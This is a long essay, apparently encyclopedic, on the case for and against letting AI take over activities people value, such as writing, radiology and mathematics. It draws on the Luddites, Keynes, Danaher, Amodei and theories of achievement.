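# Should AI Do What People Can Still Do? The Case For and Against Automating Valued Human Activities

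## What the question asks

Automating valued human activities means using machines to do things that people can still do themselves and often care about doing, such as writing, proving theorems, diagnosing illness or looking after someone. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether to hand such activities over. The question has become practical because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat people at many activities that people have always done partly for reasons other than the result.

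Washing dishes is an easier case for automation than writing a condolence letter. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a set of test tasks for household robots, asked members of the US public which of about 2,000 everyday activities they wanted a robot to do. They wanted help with a wide range, from cleaning chores to cooking large feasts. In an older survey cited in *Robot Companions* (2011), 43 percent of respondents named dishwashing as work for a household robot, one percentage point fewer than named dusting.

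A letter to a friend whose mother has died is another matter. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, studied what people think of those who use AI for personal writing. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, reports that the six studies had nearly 4,000 participants in the UK and covered tasks from computer code to marriage proposals, and that participants judged AI use most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Not everyone feels this way. Zahn (2023), in *ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity*, describes a woman who was too worn down by grief to write a eulogy after her father's sudden death, and who turned to ChatGPT despite her three sisters' misgivings.

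An activity can have two kinds of value. The *value of the product* is the good that the result does for whoever uses it, regardless of who or what made it. A clean plate is just as useful whether a person or a machine washed it. The *value in the doing* is the good that the activity does for the person who performs it, apart from the result and the pay. Someone writing to a grieving friend has to remember the woman who died and decide what to say about her, and may discover their own feelings along the way. AI can play a role in that discovery too. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of AI in romantic messages, describes people who ask AI to help them work out what they feel before they have anything to put into words. Whether this deepens their own reflection or replaces it probably depends on the person.

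Both values can vary from person to person for the same activity. Many people would like a robot to cook the feast, but others would be annoyed. The letter is also worth something to the friend who receives it, simply because somebody took trouble over it. Neither term covers that worth, since it goes to the reader and depends on who wrote the letter.

### The choice, and two questions that resemble it

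The question is who should do a task when a machine can do it at least as well as a person and people can still do it. If the machine does the task worse, the quality of the result is already a reason to keep the person. If nobody can do the task any longer, there is no choice to make. This can happen through deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. An early decision to automate can therefore prevent people from choosing differently later.

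The question is whether AI should do activities that people value, assuming it can. Whether it can is a separate question for engineers, and whether displaced workers will have an income is separate too. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) divides the problem of a world without enough work into an economic problem, how to get money to people, and a meaning problem, how people find purpose if work is no longer central to their lives. A guaranteed income, meaning regular payments that do not depend on working, could solve the first without solving the second. A retired mathematician on a good pension, for example, has no income problem but still has to decide whether to ask a machine for a proof.

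A *task* is a piece of work with a definite result, such as drafting a letter. An *activity* is something a person does that may include several tasks and may be worth doing for its own sake. Keeping up with a friend in mourning, for example, includes writing a letter, but also visiting and phoning. A *job* is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays someone to do. *Automation* means that a machine performs a task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. *Augmentation* means that a machine helps with a task that a person still directs and is responsible for. The public distinguishes between the two. Gallup found that 75 percent of US adults accept businesses' use of AI to help employees brainstorm or draft advertisements, if the business discloses it, while 53 percent accept AI that makes the final text, images or video. People can easily move from augmentation to automation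 without noticing. Someone who asks AI for a condolence letter, glances at it and sends it has automated the letter, even if they think the AI just helped.

### Three parties who choose

A person, an employer or a society can decide whether to automate an activity. A society can do so through law, professional rules or public money. Their answers can differ even when they agree on every fact about the machine.

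Suppose the doctors in a hospital write to the families of patients who die, and an AI system can draft letters the families find just as comforting. One doctor wants to keep writing hers because the half-hour makes her think about the patient once more before the next one arrives. Her employer sees half an hour she could spend in clinic. The hospital has a financial reason to consider the benefit to her only to the extent that she would leave or ask for more pay without it. Economists call such a benefit a job amenity, which is something other than pay, such as meaning, company or status, for which workers accept a lower wage.

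A health ministry has to consider all hospitals together. If they all automate, families may stop taking any such letter as a sign that a doctor thought about the person who died, even when a doctor did write it. This is an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision, and no single hospital has much reason to care about it. The ministry might still favor automation if the clinics could see enough extra patients. It also faces a constraint that the doctor does not, because under liberal political theory, as Susskind explains, the state should stay neutral between ideas of the good life. A rule that kept doctors writing for their own good would be hard to reconcile with that neutrality.

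### Why "people keep what machines cannot do" is an unstable answer

One way to avoid all this is to suppose that machines will do whatever they can and people will keep the rest. Many people still expect a good deal to be left. In a YouGov poll of June 2026, 56 percent of American workers thought that AI definitely or probably could not do other people's jobs as well.

The remainder has been shrinking quickly. In January 2023 Susskind listed medical diagnosis, legal drafting, building design and musical composition among the tasks that machines had begun to take on. As of December 2026 the strongest AI systems work for long stretches on their own and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. More than a billion people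 use AI. Gaps remain, but a case for human work that relies on a particular gap will probably have to change as AI improves.

Susskind thinks it is complacent to assume that machines will take the drudgery and leave people the meaningful work. Many of the tasks that are hard to automate are in insecure, badly paid service jobs, while diagnosis and design are among the tasks that are easier to automate.

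Gross (2026), in an essay on noperator.dev, criticizes common defenses of human work, such as that AI could never do it, does it worse, or leaves small faults of style. Gross argues that these defenses all assume humans are valuable *if* they produce high-quality output, and that this claim depends on a narrowing gap in ability. Gross would drop the condition and just say that humans are valuable.

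This defence of human worth has the great advantage of holding at any level of machine ability, but it doesn't settle who should write the letter. A person can believe that humans are valuable without condition and still give every household task to a machine, just as people buy bread instead of baking it and nobody thinks less of them. Protecting human worth is therefore a bad reason for keeping an activity, and anyone who wants to keep it needs a better one.

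Gross adds in an aside that a creative work has both a form and an intent behind it. It is hard to produce the form by hand without the intent, but AI can supply plenty of form to someone who has barely decided what they mean. Gross gives the example of someone who asks for a resignation letter, reads it and guesses that it looks good. A friend of Gross's would rather receive the prompt than the email an AI wrote from it, since the prompt at least shows what the sender meant. If that is right, "as well as a person" is harder to judge for a letter than for a plate, because a reader may want to know what the sender thinks as much as they want good sentences.

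### The Luddites, Morris and Keynes

The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1817, were mostly skilled artisans. They objected to employers who used machines and less-skilled labour to push down wages and make inferior goods, and Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, rejects their popular reputation as enemies of technology. The Nottinghamshire stocking-knitters complained that employers used wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut and sewed into stockings instead of knitting each stocking in one piece. They also complained that employers hired "colts", workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. War, lost export markets and high food prices made their situation worse, and Binfield thinks those pressures mattered more than the machines did.

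The documents mostly support this. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reprints one in which a Nottingham magistrate wrote in February 1812 that the leading motive was resentment of hosiers (stocking merchants) who paid less than the going price. But a reward poster from the same collection describes an attack that winter on five frames that had all been working at full price, so the attacks did not always fit the theory. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the Luddites also petitioned and wrote to officials, both before they began breaking machines and while they were doing so.

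The knitters' case is a poor fit for the modern question, since by their own account the machines did the work worse. They fought over wages, the quality of the goods, the standing of their trade, and who got to decide. Employers were choosing alone, and the knitters wanted the old apprenticeship law to have a part in the decision. The reply came in a Manchester handbill of March 1812, headed "Fellow Weavers!", which appealed bluntly to the value of the product. Its author argued that machines made cloth cheap for thousands, and asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?"

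William Morris, the English designer and socialist, gave the classic defence of the value of doing the work itself in 1884. He rejected the idea that all labour is good in itself, which he thought convenient for people who lived off the labour of others. He thought work was worth doing if it offered hope of rest, of a product worth having, and of pleasure in the work itself, and he called all other work toil. He wanted machines to cut unattractive labour to a very light burden, but he expected that people who no longer feared for their subsistence would use machinery somewhat less, because they would come to enjoy handiwork. If a job that seemed necessary could never be anything but a torment, he preferred to leave it undone. He did not consider that a machine might do the pleasant work better than the craftsman.

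In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) asked what would happen if the need to work went away. He predicted that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, and that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. He thought this was good news, but it also frightened him because humanity would lose its "traditional purpose" and have to learn how to use its freedom. The essay has little evidence on how that would go. It cites the well-to-do wives of his day, whose wealth had relieved them of cooking and mending and who found nothing more amusing to do, and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at leisure. He expected people to be glad of small duties, and suggested three-hour shifts to share out the remaining work.

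Keynes's forecast of a three-hour working day has not come true. A 2026 post on Econlib, an economics site, puts the average American working week at 34.2 hours in 2024, against roughly 47 in Keynes's time. It explains that people keep working because resources, including time, are still scarce, and that when a machine frees an hour, people find something else they want. The post also says the Luddites were wrong, because a skilled textile worker now earns about £29,000 a year, against under £5,000 in 1800 after adjusting for inflation. But a rise spread over two centuries did not help a stocking-knitter who had to eat in the winter of 1812. The post is more persuasive about Keynes, but it addresses only his forecast. If people still work because they need the income, we don't yet know what most of them would do without that need.

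### What evidence can and cannot settle

Facts alone cannot show what people ought to keep doing, but most opinions on the matter rely on facts that can be checked. For example, "Fellow Weavers!" claims that four times as many spinners and weavers had work since the invention of machinery, which a historian can test. It also claims that gains to the many outweighed the complaints of the few. Counting weavers has no bearing on that second claim. It has to be judged by argument, which can reveal a hidden premise or show what else a person must accept if they accept the claim. Argument cannot show how many people get anything from their work.

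A model shows what follows from its assumptions. Keynes calculated that capital growing at 2 percent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, which is roughly right. But his prediction of a short working day depended on a separate assumption, that people would satisfy their basic needs and then turn to other things. A model that includes the value people find in doing an activity can show how much of it a market would preserve, but the modeller has to get the size of that value from outside the model.

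Experiments are better at identifying causes. Digital Watch's *Study warns against using AI for Valentine’s messages* reports that, in the Kent research, people who used AI for personal messages came across as lazier and less caring even when the writing was good and they had disclosed the AI. Bad prose or concealment therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Such a study cannot establish whether the judgement is fair or whether it will last once everybody writes this way. The judgement may already be changing in places. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI as a sign of real effort, and one was close to tears when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her.

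Studies of whole towns, trades and countries reveal effects that a short experiment misses, such as what happens to people years after their work disappears. But Susskind points out that researchers have measured the link between work and meaning in societies that put work at the centre of adult life, and the link might not hold in a society that did not. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan ignoble, so attitudes to work have changed before.

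Surveys record people's wants and beliefs, and either can be mistaken. *Why Automate This?* (2025) improves on simply asking people by comparing their wish for household robots with national data on how long Americans spend on each activity and how they feel while doing it. Even so, people may want to be rid of an activity and then miss it. Keynes quotes the epitaph a charwoman wrote for herself, in which she looked forward to doing nothing for ever and ever, and he doubted that she would have enjoyed it. If a large majority wants an activity automated, that is a good reason to build the machine but a much weaker reason to take the activity away from people who would rather keep it.

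## The arguments for letting AI take over

The four main arguments for letting machines take over valued activities concern the people an activity serves, the people who do it for pay, the wealth of society, and individual freedom. They justify different amounts of automation, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### The people served come first

A patient who has a scan wants the hospital to find the cancer, and doesn't much care whether the radiologist had an interesting morning. This suggests a short argument:

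1. If a person does a task for others, the satisfaction they get from it cannot justify serious harm to those others.
2. At some tasks a machine does less serious harm than a person. It misses fewer cancers, say, or causes fewer crashes.
3. Machines should therefore do those tasks, even if people love doing them.

The following example uses invented numbers. Ten radiologists together read 100,000 screening scans a year, and 600 of the scans show a cancer. The radiologists miss 20 percent of the cancers, or 120. An AI system would miss 15 percent, or 90, with the same number of false alarms and at the same cost. If the AI read the scans alone, it would catch 30 more cancers a year. Suppose that a missed cancer shortens a patient's healthy life by two years on average, and that the health service values each year of healthy life at $50,000. The 30 patients would then gain 60 years, worth $3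 million.

The radiologists enjoy reading scans, and each would give up $15,000 a year in pay to keep doing it. Keeping the work is therefore worth $150,000 a year to all ten together, a twentieth of what the patients would gain. It would outweigh the patients' gain only if each radiologist valued it at more than $300,000 a year. Even then, many people would rightly side with the patients. A patient shouldn't lose two years of life because her radiologist is rich enough to give up $400,000 a year to keep reading scans.

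The argument for the AI is weaker if the gap in miss rates is smaller. If the AI missed 19.75 percent of the cancers, it would find an average of 1.5 more a year than the radiologists do, and the patients' gain and the radiologists' enjoyment would each be worth $150,000. If the miss rates were equal, the enjoyment would be a reason to keep the radiologists, unless the machine was cheaper and the savings paid for other care. Low stakes also weaken the argument. A best man who writes a less funny speech than an AI would have written does nobody serious harm, so he can write it himself with a clear conscience.

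The example also leaves out the option of using both the AI and a radiologist. If the radiologist checked the AI's work and caught 30 of its 90 misses without adding mistakes of her own, the same premises would support keeping her.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei is sceptical that a preference for human carers will keep caring work safe from this argument. His sister had medical problems during a pregnancy and felt that her doctors weren't giving her the answers or support she needed. She found that the AI model Claude had a better bedside manner, and it was also better at diagnosing the problem. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has an interest in the story. But if a patient prefers the AI on both counts, it is hard to insist on the doctor for her sake.

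Opponents can point out that people already put others at risk for their own enjoyment. A Sunday drive for pleasure makes a fatal crash very slightly more likely, yet almost nobody thinks the driver should stay at home, so opponents can ask why the radiologist must give way. One reply is that the risk from a single drive is tiny and drivers mostly impose it on each other, whereas patients get nothing in return for the radiologist's pleasure. Also, until recently nobody could have the outing unless somebody drove. If self-driving cars become much safer than people, the case for Sunday driving on public roads gets weaker, and keen drivers may have to go to a track. The objection does show that the first premise needs the word "serious", because without it the argument would forbid far too much.

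### Most paid work is bad for the people who do it

John Danaher, a lecturer in law at the National University of Ireland, Galway, thinks that people who like their work, as the radiologists in the example did, should be more suspicious of it. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that people should hasten the end of human work.

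He sets out the reasoning more briefly in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Case Against Work*. By work he means any activity that someone does for money or in the hope of it. This includes unpaid internships but not housework. He stops short of saying that work is bad by its very nature, since a different economy might make it good. But he also wants to say more than that some jobs are bad, because a critic could answer that people should reform those jobs or find better ones. So he makes a claim about structure, which leads to his conclusion in three steps:

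1. The labour market in most developed countries has settled into a pattern that makes work very bad for many people, and it is getting worse.
2. Workers and employers cannot escape the pattern one by one, because each of them is already acting sensibly given what the others do.
3. Machines could produce what people need, and redistribution could get it to them. People should therefore welcome machines that make work unnecessary.

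Danaher gives three reasons for the first step. One is that employers dominate their workers. They can search bags, test for drugs and change schedules at short notice, and the insurer Aetna paid staff a bonus for proving that they slept at least eight hours a night. Like the philosopher Philip Pettit, Danaher thinks such power undermines freedom even if the employer never uses it, because workers still have to stay in favour. Another reason is that companies have outsourced so many functions that more workers now live on short contracts with few benefits and pay costs that employers used to cover. The third is that work occupies people's minds outside working hours. Danaher's contract pays him for 37.5 hours a week, but he feels guilty whenever he is away from his desk, and he thinks people now run marathons partly to impress employers.

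An obvious objection is that many workers say they like their jobs. Danaher accepts that some workers have good jobs, but thinks they should reject the system anyway, out of concern for others or because they could be its next victims. He also tells readers of the book that they should hate their jobs even if they enjoy them. This reply is convincing for some of his complaints, since an employee who likes her job is still at her boss's mercy if he can fire her at will. It is much less convincing for the complaint about mental space, because someone who says she never thinks about work at weekends is probably the best judge of that.

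A bigger problem for Danaher is that the faults he lists come mostly from employers' power and workers' need for money, and machines don't remove either. A warehouse worker who competes with robots for shifts is even less able to refuse a bag search. She needs an income she can live on without the job. Danaher can accept this, since he makes redistribution a condition of his conclusion, but then a guaranteed income would do most of the good, and the machines would matter mainly because they help to pay for it. Stronger labour law might also help. Danaher doubts it, because many workers don't know their rights or are afraid to use them, and many employers break the rules. Yet he also says that protection varies a lot between countries and is particularly weak in the US, which suggests that law makes some difference.

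Even if Danaher is right, his argument covers only what people do for money. Horwath (2026), in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, describes a man on a commuter train who spent over half an hour talking in a monotone on a call about profit margins and cost structures. When the train stopped, he took out a half-finished hat he was knitting for his niece, and for the first time that morning he looked proud. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates Danaher's position, which implies that an AI should take over the call but not the knitting. Danaher thinks that automating life outside work threatens people's wellbeing, partly because it blocks achievement. His proposed remedy, a move into games and other virtual worlds, is controversial.

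### Abundance

Other writers want machines to take every job, good or bad. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Fortune reported that Besiroglu had earlier co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI, and that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor when he announced Mechanize.

*Life after work* (2025) argues that full automation should come as soon as possible because it will make most people far better off. It predicts that machines that can do every job will multiply output many times over. Wages will collapse, it argues, but people will still have investments, property and government payments, which will grow with the economy. The hoped-for benefits include cures for chronic diseases and a reversal of ageing.

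The argument depends most on its premise about government payments, which they support with history. Public social spending in developed countries rose from under 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. Farm and factory machines made families rich enough to stop sending children to work, and societies came to see childhood as a time for education and play. They also cite Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if full automation raised US output tenfold, which they consider a very conservative estimate, and tax revenue rose with it, Social Security could pay everyone more than $150,000 a year from the age of 18.

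These comparisons show less than they seem to. Children who left the fields went to school to prepare for adult work, so we can learn little from their history about adults who have no work to prepare for. Qatari citizens benefit from the migrants because the state favours citizens, and the comparison holds only if people would keep the same control over trillions of machines. Social spending also grew while governments depended on their people's labour. Amodei worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this dependence helps hold democracy together, and that the social contract may stop working if ordinary people lose their economic leverage. Barnett and colleagues reply that the rich have less political influence than people think, since they have failed to stop progressive taxes. They admit that people who own almost nothing could starve, but think the risk is quite small for citizens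 of rich democracies, a group that excludes most of the world's people.

### Desirable is not the same as inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, also argue that full automation is inevitable. They say that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, separately discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Societies have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but only because other fuels could replace nuclear power and cloning would take decades to bring benefits. AI, they argue, offers enormous advantages quickly. Tools that help a worker will lose out to full automation because the worker's time limits them, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

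Full automation wouldn't be good just because it was inevitable. Ageing has been inevitable so far, and Barnett and colleagues hope to reverse it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller complains that the essay defends inevitability at length but spends only a paragraph and a half on the benefits, without evidence. *Life after work* came out two weeks later and supplies much of what was missing.

If automation were inevitable, there would be little point in forbidding it. But the essay is mainly about whether somebody will build the machines. Barnett and colleagues concede that societies may be able to delay or regulate the use of a technology, and use is what a hospital or health ministry has to decide. Critics also reject the claim that building the machines is inevitable. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, thinks that people can steer which technologies arrive first, and Kulveit objects that the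 argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

Amodei's own position has changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and thought only a slight moderation was realistic. By September 2026 he was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) are about losing control of AI systems rather than losing jobs, but if companies can slow down for one reason, they can presumably do it for another.

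### Would people still have a purpose?

Amodei also hopes for abundance, and he has said more than the Mechanize founders about what people would do with their time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he argues that a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that doesn't seem to bother them much. He says he might spend a day trying to bike up a mountain faster, and he doesn't mind that someone else is much faster. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people will still be able to spend years on a difficult project.

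This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only the best performer can enjoy an activity, but a weaker one for someone whose satisfaction comes from being useful. An average family doctor's patients need her because the best doctor in the world can't see them all, but an AI that outperforms her could. Amodei accepts that people may now get meaning from the economic value they produce. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he says that society will have to break the link between producing that value and feeling worthwhile, and that it may handle the change badly.

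In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), his essay on regulation and taxes, Amodei calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and urges people to do everything they can to minimise or prevent it. He writes that meaning, purpose and agency ultimately matter more than income, but that policy cannot supply them directly and can at best buy time. Anthropic's accompanying policy framework likewise says that there is dignity in work and that people are more than their jobs. Amodei expects people to flourish without economically useful work but still wants to protect their jobs. These views are consistent if the danger lies in the transition, though he also thinks AI will eventually be able to do everything.

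Ruxandra Teslo argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026) that AI leaders are offering the wrong kind of good. She has a background in biology and considers curing disease a noble mission. But she argues that work gives people agency, status, belonging and a sense of control, and that promising cures does nothing to calm their fear of losing these. She doesn't think the cures would be worth having if most people's lives were permanently downgraded in exchange. She thinks society talks about curing cancer because it has clear words for health and comfort but has become much less sure how to talk about dignity and purpose.

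Teslo cites polling in which Americans overwhelmingly prefer new well-paid jobs to direct income support as the response to AI. This fits her view, but some of those people may simply feel that a wage is safer than a benefit that the next government might cut.

The economist Tyler Cowen expected that after human-level AI, people would have too much meaning in their lives rather than too little, and would be exhausted by it. But he was talking about himself and his audience, and his account of how much busier AI had made him is unlikely to comfort someone it has put out of work. A stronger argument is that a person who dies of cancer loses all their agency at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, so even a short delay can be very harmful to people who are ill at the time. People whose jobs give them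 hardly any control also have less of it to lose, although they too have ambitions and things they are proud of.

Teslo leaves open whether society has to choose between cures and human purpose. In many cases it probably doesn't have to. Faster drug discovery may require AI to do research that scientists love, and the benefit to patients is a strong reason to let it. But curing cancer doesn't require AI to write novels or run nursery schools. The Mechanize founders link the coming age of invention to automating the industries that support innovation, which would still leave people a great deal to do.

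### Freedom and the problem of make-work

Perhaps each person can decide whether to use AI. People who value writing novels can keep writing them even if a machine can do it too. Amodei's bike ride is a similar case, since cars have long been able to climb mountains and cyclists don't seem to care. Banning the machine, however, would stop everyone who would rather use it. If people should be free to arrange their own lives, the law should permit the machine and leave the choice to them.

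People who argue this way also tend to dislike make-work, meaning jobs that exist only to keep someone busy. Suppose a town hall has an AI that answers residents' letters perfectly well, but also pays six clerks to write answers that are filed away unread. The clerks are unlikely to find the work satisfying if they know this, and the town hall is deceiving them if they don't. Either way, the residents pay for it, and it would be more honest to give the clerks the money and let them stay at home.

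Some protected jobs are different. A public orchestra doesn't hide the existence of recordings, and its audience comes to hear people play. A hospital might keep a few radiologists in practice in case the AI fails. A reasonable test is whether the employer could tell the workers exactly why their jobs exist without spoiling those jobs. The clerks' jobs fail that test, and perhaps some jobs that no policy set out to protect fail it too. Susskind reports that almost 40 percent of people in the UK think their own work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

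If a government has to choose between a guaranteed income and a guaranteed job, Susskind explains, the choice depends on whether policymakers think work gives people a kind of meaning they can't get elsewhere. If it does, a guaranteed job looks better, but only if there is enough useful work to hand out. Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that companies might keep paying employees long after those employees stop producing economic value in the usual sense, which would be generous but seems more like a pension than a job.

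The argument from freedom is weakest for activities that people can't do alone. A person can knit a hat with needles, wool and a free evening, but a radiologist needs patients, a scanner, years of training and colleagues to discuss difficult scans with. Once AI reads the scans, the hospital has no reason to pay for these things just so that she can keep doing it. The law still allows her to read scans, but in practice she can't, and younger doctors never learn how. The profession can end this way even if each hospital chose sensibly and nobody decided to end it.

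Defenders of free choice can answer that nobody has a right to customers. When villagers start buying their bread at the supermarket, the baker loses his shop, but they haven't wronged him and he can still bake at home. People with more money and free time could also set up their own choirs, workshops and seminars. This is a good answer for activities that enthusiasts can organise, but it doesn't help the radiologist much, because rereading old scans in an amateur club wouldn't help any patients.

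Consent isn't always enough to justify handing decisions to AI either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines an AI that watches everything a person does and tells them what to do and say, so that they live a "good" life with no freedom or pride in accomplishment. He thinks ordinary business incentives and nominally voluntary transactions could lead to this. Even if each piece of advice might be worth taking, the person might later wish they had taken less of it.

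The argument from freedom also fits badly with the argument that full automation is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues expect companies that resist automation to struggle or be forced to adapt, and countries that reject AI to fall far behind. If competition is that fierce, employers who would like to keep people on a task can't afford to, and people who want to do it for a living can't find an employer. They would keep only the activities they can pay for themselves or that somebody else will subsidise. A subsidy for training and workplaces would leave everyone free to use AI, though taxpayers who don't care about the activity would have to help pay for it.

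## Achievement, and whether games can supply it

Subsidising an activity that a machine does better makes sense only if the activity is worth something to the people who do it. Part of that worth is enjoyment, but people also value things they didn't much enjoy at the time, such as running a marathon or writing a thesis. Some philosophers explain this by saying that doing something difficult, and doing it well, is good in itself. If they are right, people can lose something when an AI takes over a difficult activity, even if the results are perfect and everybody has an income.

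### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory from her book *Achievement*. She defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that culminates in a product. The product can be a thing, such as a novel, or a state of affairs, such as being on top of Mount Everest, and it needn't have any value. For example, Paula Radcliffe's record marathon was a great achievement, although crossing a finish line has no value.

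The process has to be difficult for the person doing it. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for someone with one arm, but not for most other people. Reaching the summit of Everest is hardly an achievement for someone who gets there by helicopter instead of climbing. The person also has to carry out the process competently, which excludes blind luck. Danaher explains in *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) that winning the lottery is exceptionally difficult but is not an achievement, because the winner exercised no skill. Bradford allows for some luck, and counts the development of penicillin as an achievement even though it involved plenty of luck.

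It is odd that difficulty should make anything better, since people usually try to avoid it. Bradford's explanation is a form of perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is good for people to exercise the capacities that are most characteristic of human beings.
2. The will is one of these capacities, and reason is another.
3. Difficult activities exercise the will a great deal, and competent ones exercise reason.
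4. Achievements are therefore good in themselves, whatever their products are worth.

The claim about the will is the easiest to doubt. Holding grudges is characteristic of humans too, and nobody thinks people should practise it, so Bradford needs a reason to count the will but not grudges. Her best evidence is what people do with their free time. An opponent might say that if difficulty were good, people should wash their clothes on a washboard. Bradford answers that people do similar things, such as baking bread when they could easily get better bread elsewhere. She still thinks people should skip the washboard, partly because they have more valuable achievements to pursue, and she adds that obligations to other people, to a job or to oneself often matter more than achievement. But hobbies are ambiguous evidence, because home bakers may just like the smell, and few of them would swap a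 good oven for a bad one to make baking harder.

Difficulty can also get in the way of achievement. Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, discusses another philosopher's example of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are both naturally gifted poets. He becomes famous, while she has to fit her writing around the housework and writes worse poems. She struggled more than he did, but it would be strange to credit a sexist society with making her poems more valuable when it stopped her from developing her gift. The Harvard philosopher Zoë Johnson King says in the Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?* (2025) that she loves trying hard and thinks effort usually earns credit. But she doesn't see effort as an end in itself, and she is happy to outsource work when only the result matters. The most plausible claim is that difficulty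 adds value when it draws on a person's abilities, though other things can outweigh it.

John Tasioulas, an Oxford professor of ethics, gives achievement a larger role in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* (2024). He thinks work is good for people in several ways, but that achievement is plausibly the central one and helps to explain the others. For example, part of the value of having colleagues is cooperating with them on something hard and worthwhile. His definition of achievement is narrower than Bradford's because it requires a worthwhile end. The harder the challenge and the more worthwhile the end, the more valuable the achievement. He would still give bomb disposal to a robot, because the danger is a good enough reason to give up the achievement.

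AI can therefore threaten achievement by making a task too easy, or by making a person's effort unnecessary for reaching the goal, even if the task is still just as hard.

### Three ways to get a proof

In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas' *Games and the Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka gives a simple way to score achievements. Each goal that a person reaches by more than luck is worth one point, plus one point for every other goal they reached as a means to it. For example, a mathematician might prove a theorem using two lemmas, which are smaller results, each of which needs two calculations. The four calculations are worth one point each, the two lemmas three each, and the theorem seven, which makes 17. Seven unconnected calculations would be worth only seven. Hurka calls the model artificial, and the exact numbers mean little, but it captures the idea that a long proof is a greater achievement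 than a series of unconnected calculations.

If she finds the proof alone, she gets all 17 points. She also meets Bradford's conditions, because the work was hard and she knew what she was doing.

Now suppose she proves one lemma and an AI proves the other. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, judge achievements by the value of the result, the person's contribution to it, the effort and time they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily. The theorem is as valuable as before, and she still chose to work on it, but she contributed less and put in less effort and time. In Hurka's model, the AI's lemma is a single easy goal with nothing beneath it. She gets 11 points in total: five for the theorem, three for her own lemma, two for its calculations and one for the AI's lemma.

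But if the AI saves her a month and she uses it to prove a third lemma, one that is as hard as her first and strengthens the theorem, her total rises to 19, which is more than she would have achieved without the AI. Karlan expects people to respond this way because most human skills are nowhere near their limits. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is similarly hopeful about mathematics, since solving a problem can raise new questions. But if the AI could have proved the third lemma too, she had no practical need to do it herself.

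In the last case, she types the conjecture into an AI, asks for a proof and gets one. The theorem is the same, but she scores only about one point. If the AI usually fails at such problems, she is like the lottery winner. If it nearly always succeeds, she is like the helicopter passenger, who knew she would get to the top. So making AI more reliable removes the luck without turning the request into an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an achievement gap, in which something valuable happens but people can claim little or no credit for it. It is the counterpart of what ethicists call a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and it is hard to find anyone to blame.

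When an AI proves a theorem, mathematicians can still do the difficult work of understanding the proof. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that even a sound AI proof is worth nothing to mathematics unless it gets human mathematicians to engage with its ideas. That seems too strong if an engineer can use the theorem without understanding the proof. But explaining a strange proof well takes skill, so it can also be an achievement. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) mentions that the mathematician Terence Tao posted a "digestion" of a new counterexample on his blog, apparently to show how people can contribute when research is automated.

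The same paper predicts that readers will learn little about the value of human authors from their AI-assisted work, and that the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to keep proving themselves to each other. The mathematician who scored 19 achieved a great deal, but colleagues who see only the finished paper don't have enough evidence to tell her easily from someone who typed one prompt.

### Directing the machine

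Defenders of AI can reply that directing a machine is an achievement too, just as an architect achieves something without laying bricks. Danaher and Nyholm partly agree, since people who design a product and leave a machine to build it keep the creative work. Their clearest example of a worker whose tasks lose value is someone who used to make the product and now keeps the machines running, a supporting role like that of a musician's road crew. They think tasks also lose value for workers who follow a machine's orders, such as an Amazon warehouse worker who walks an algorithm's route and has no room to be creative.

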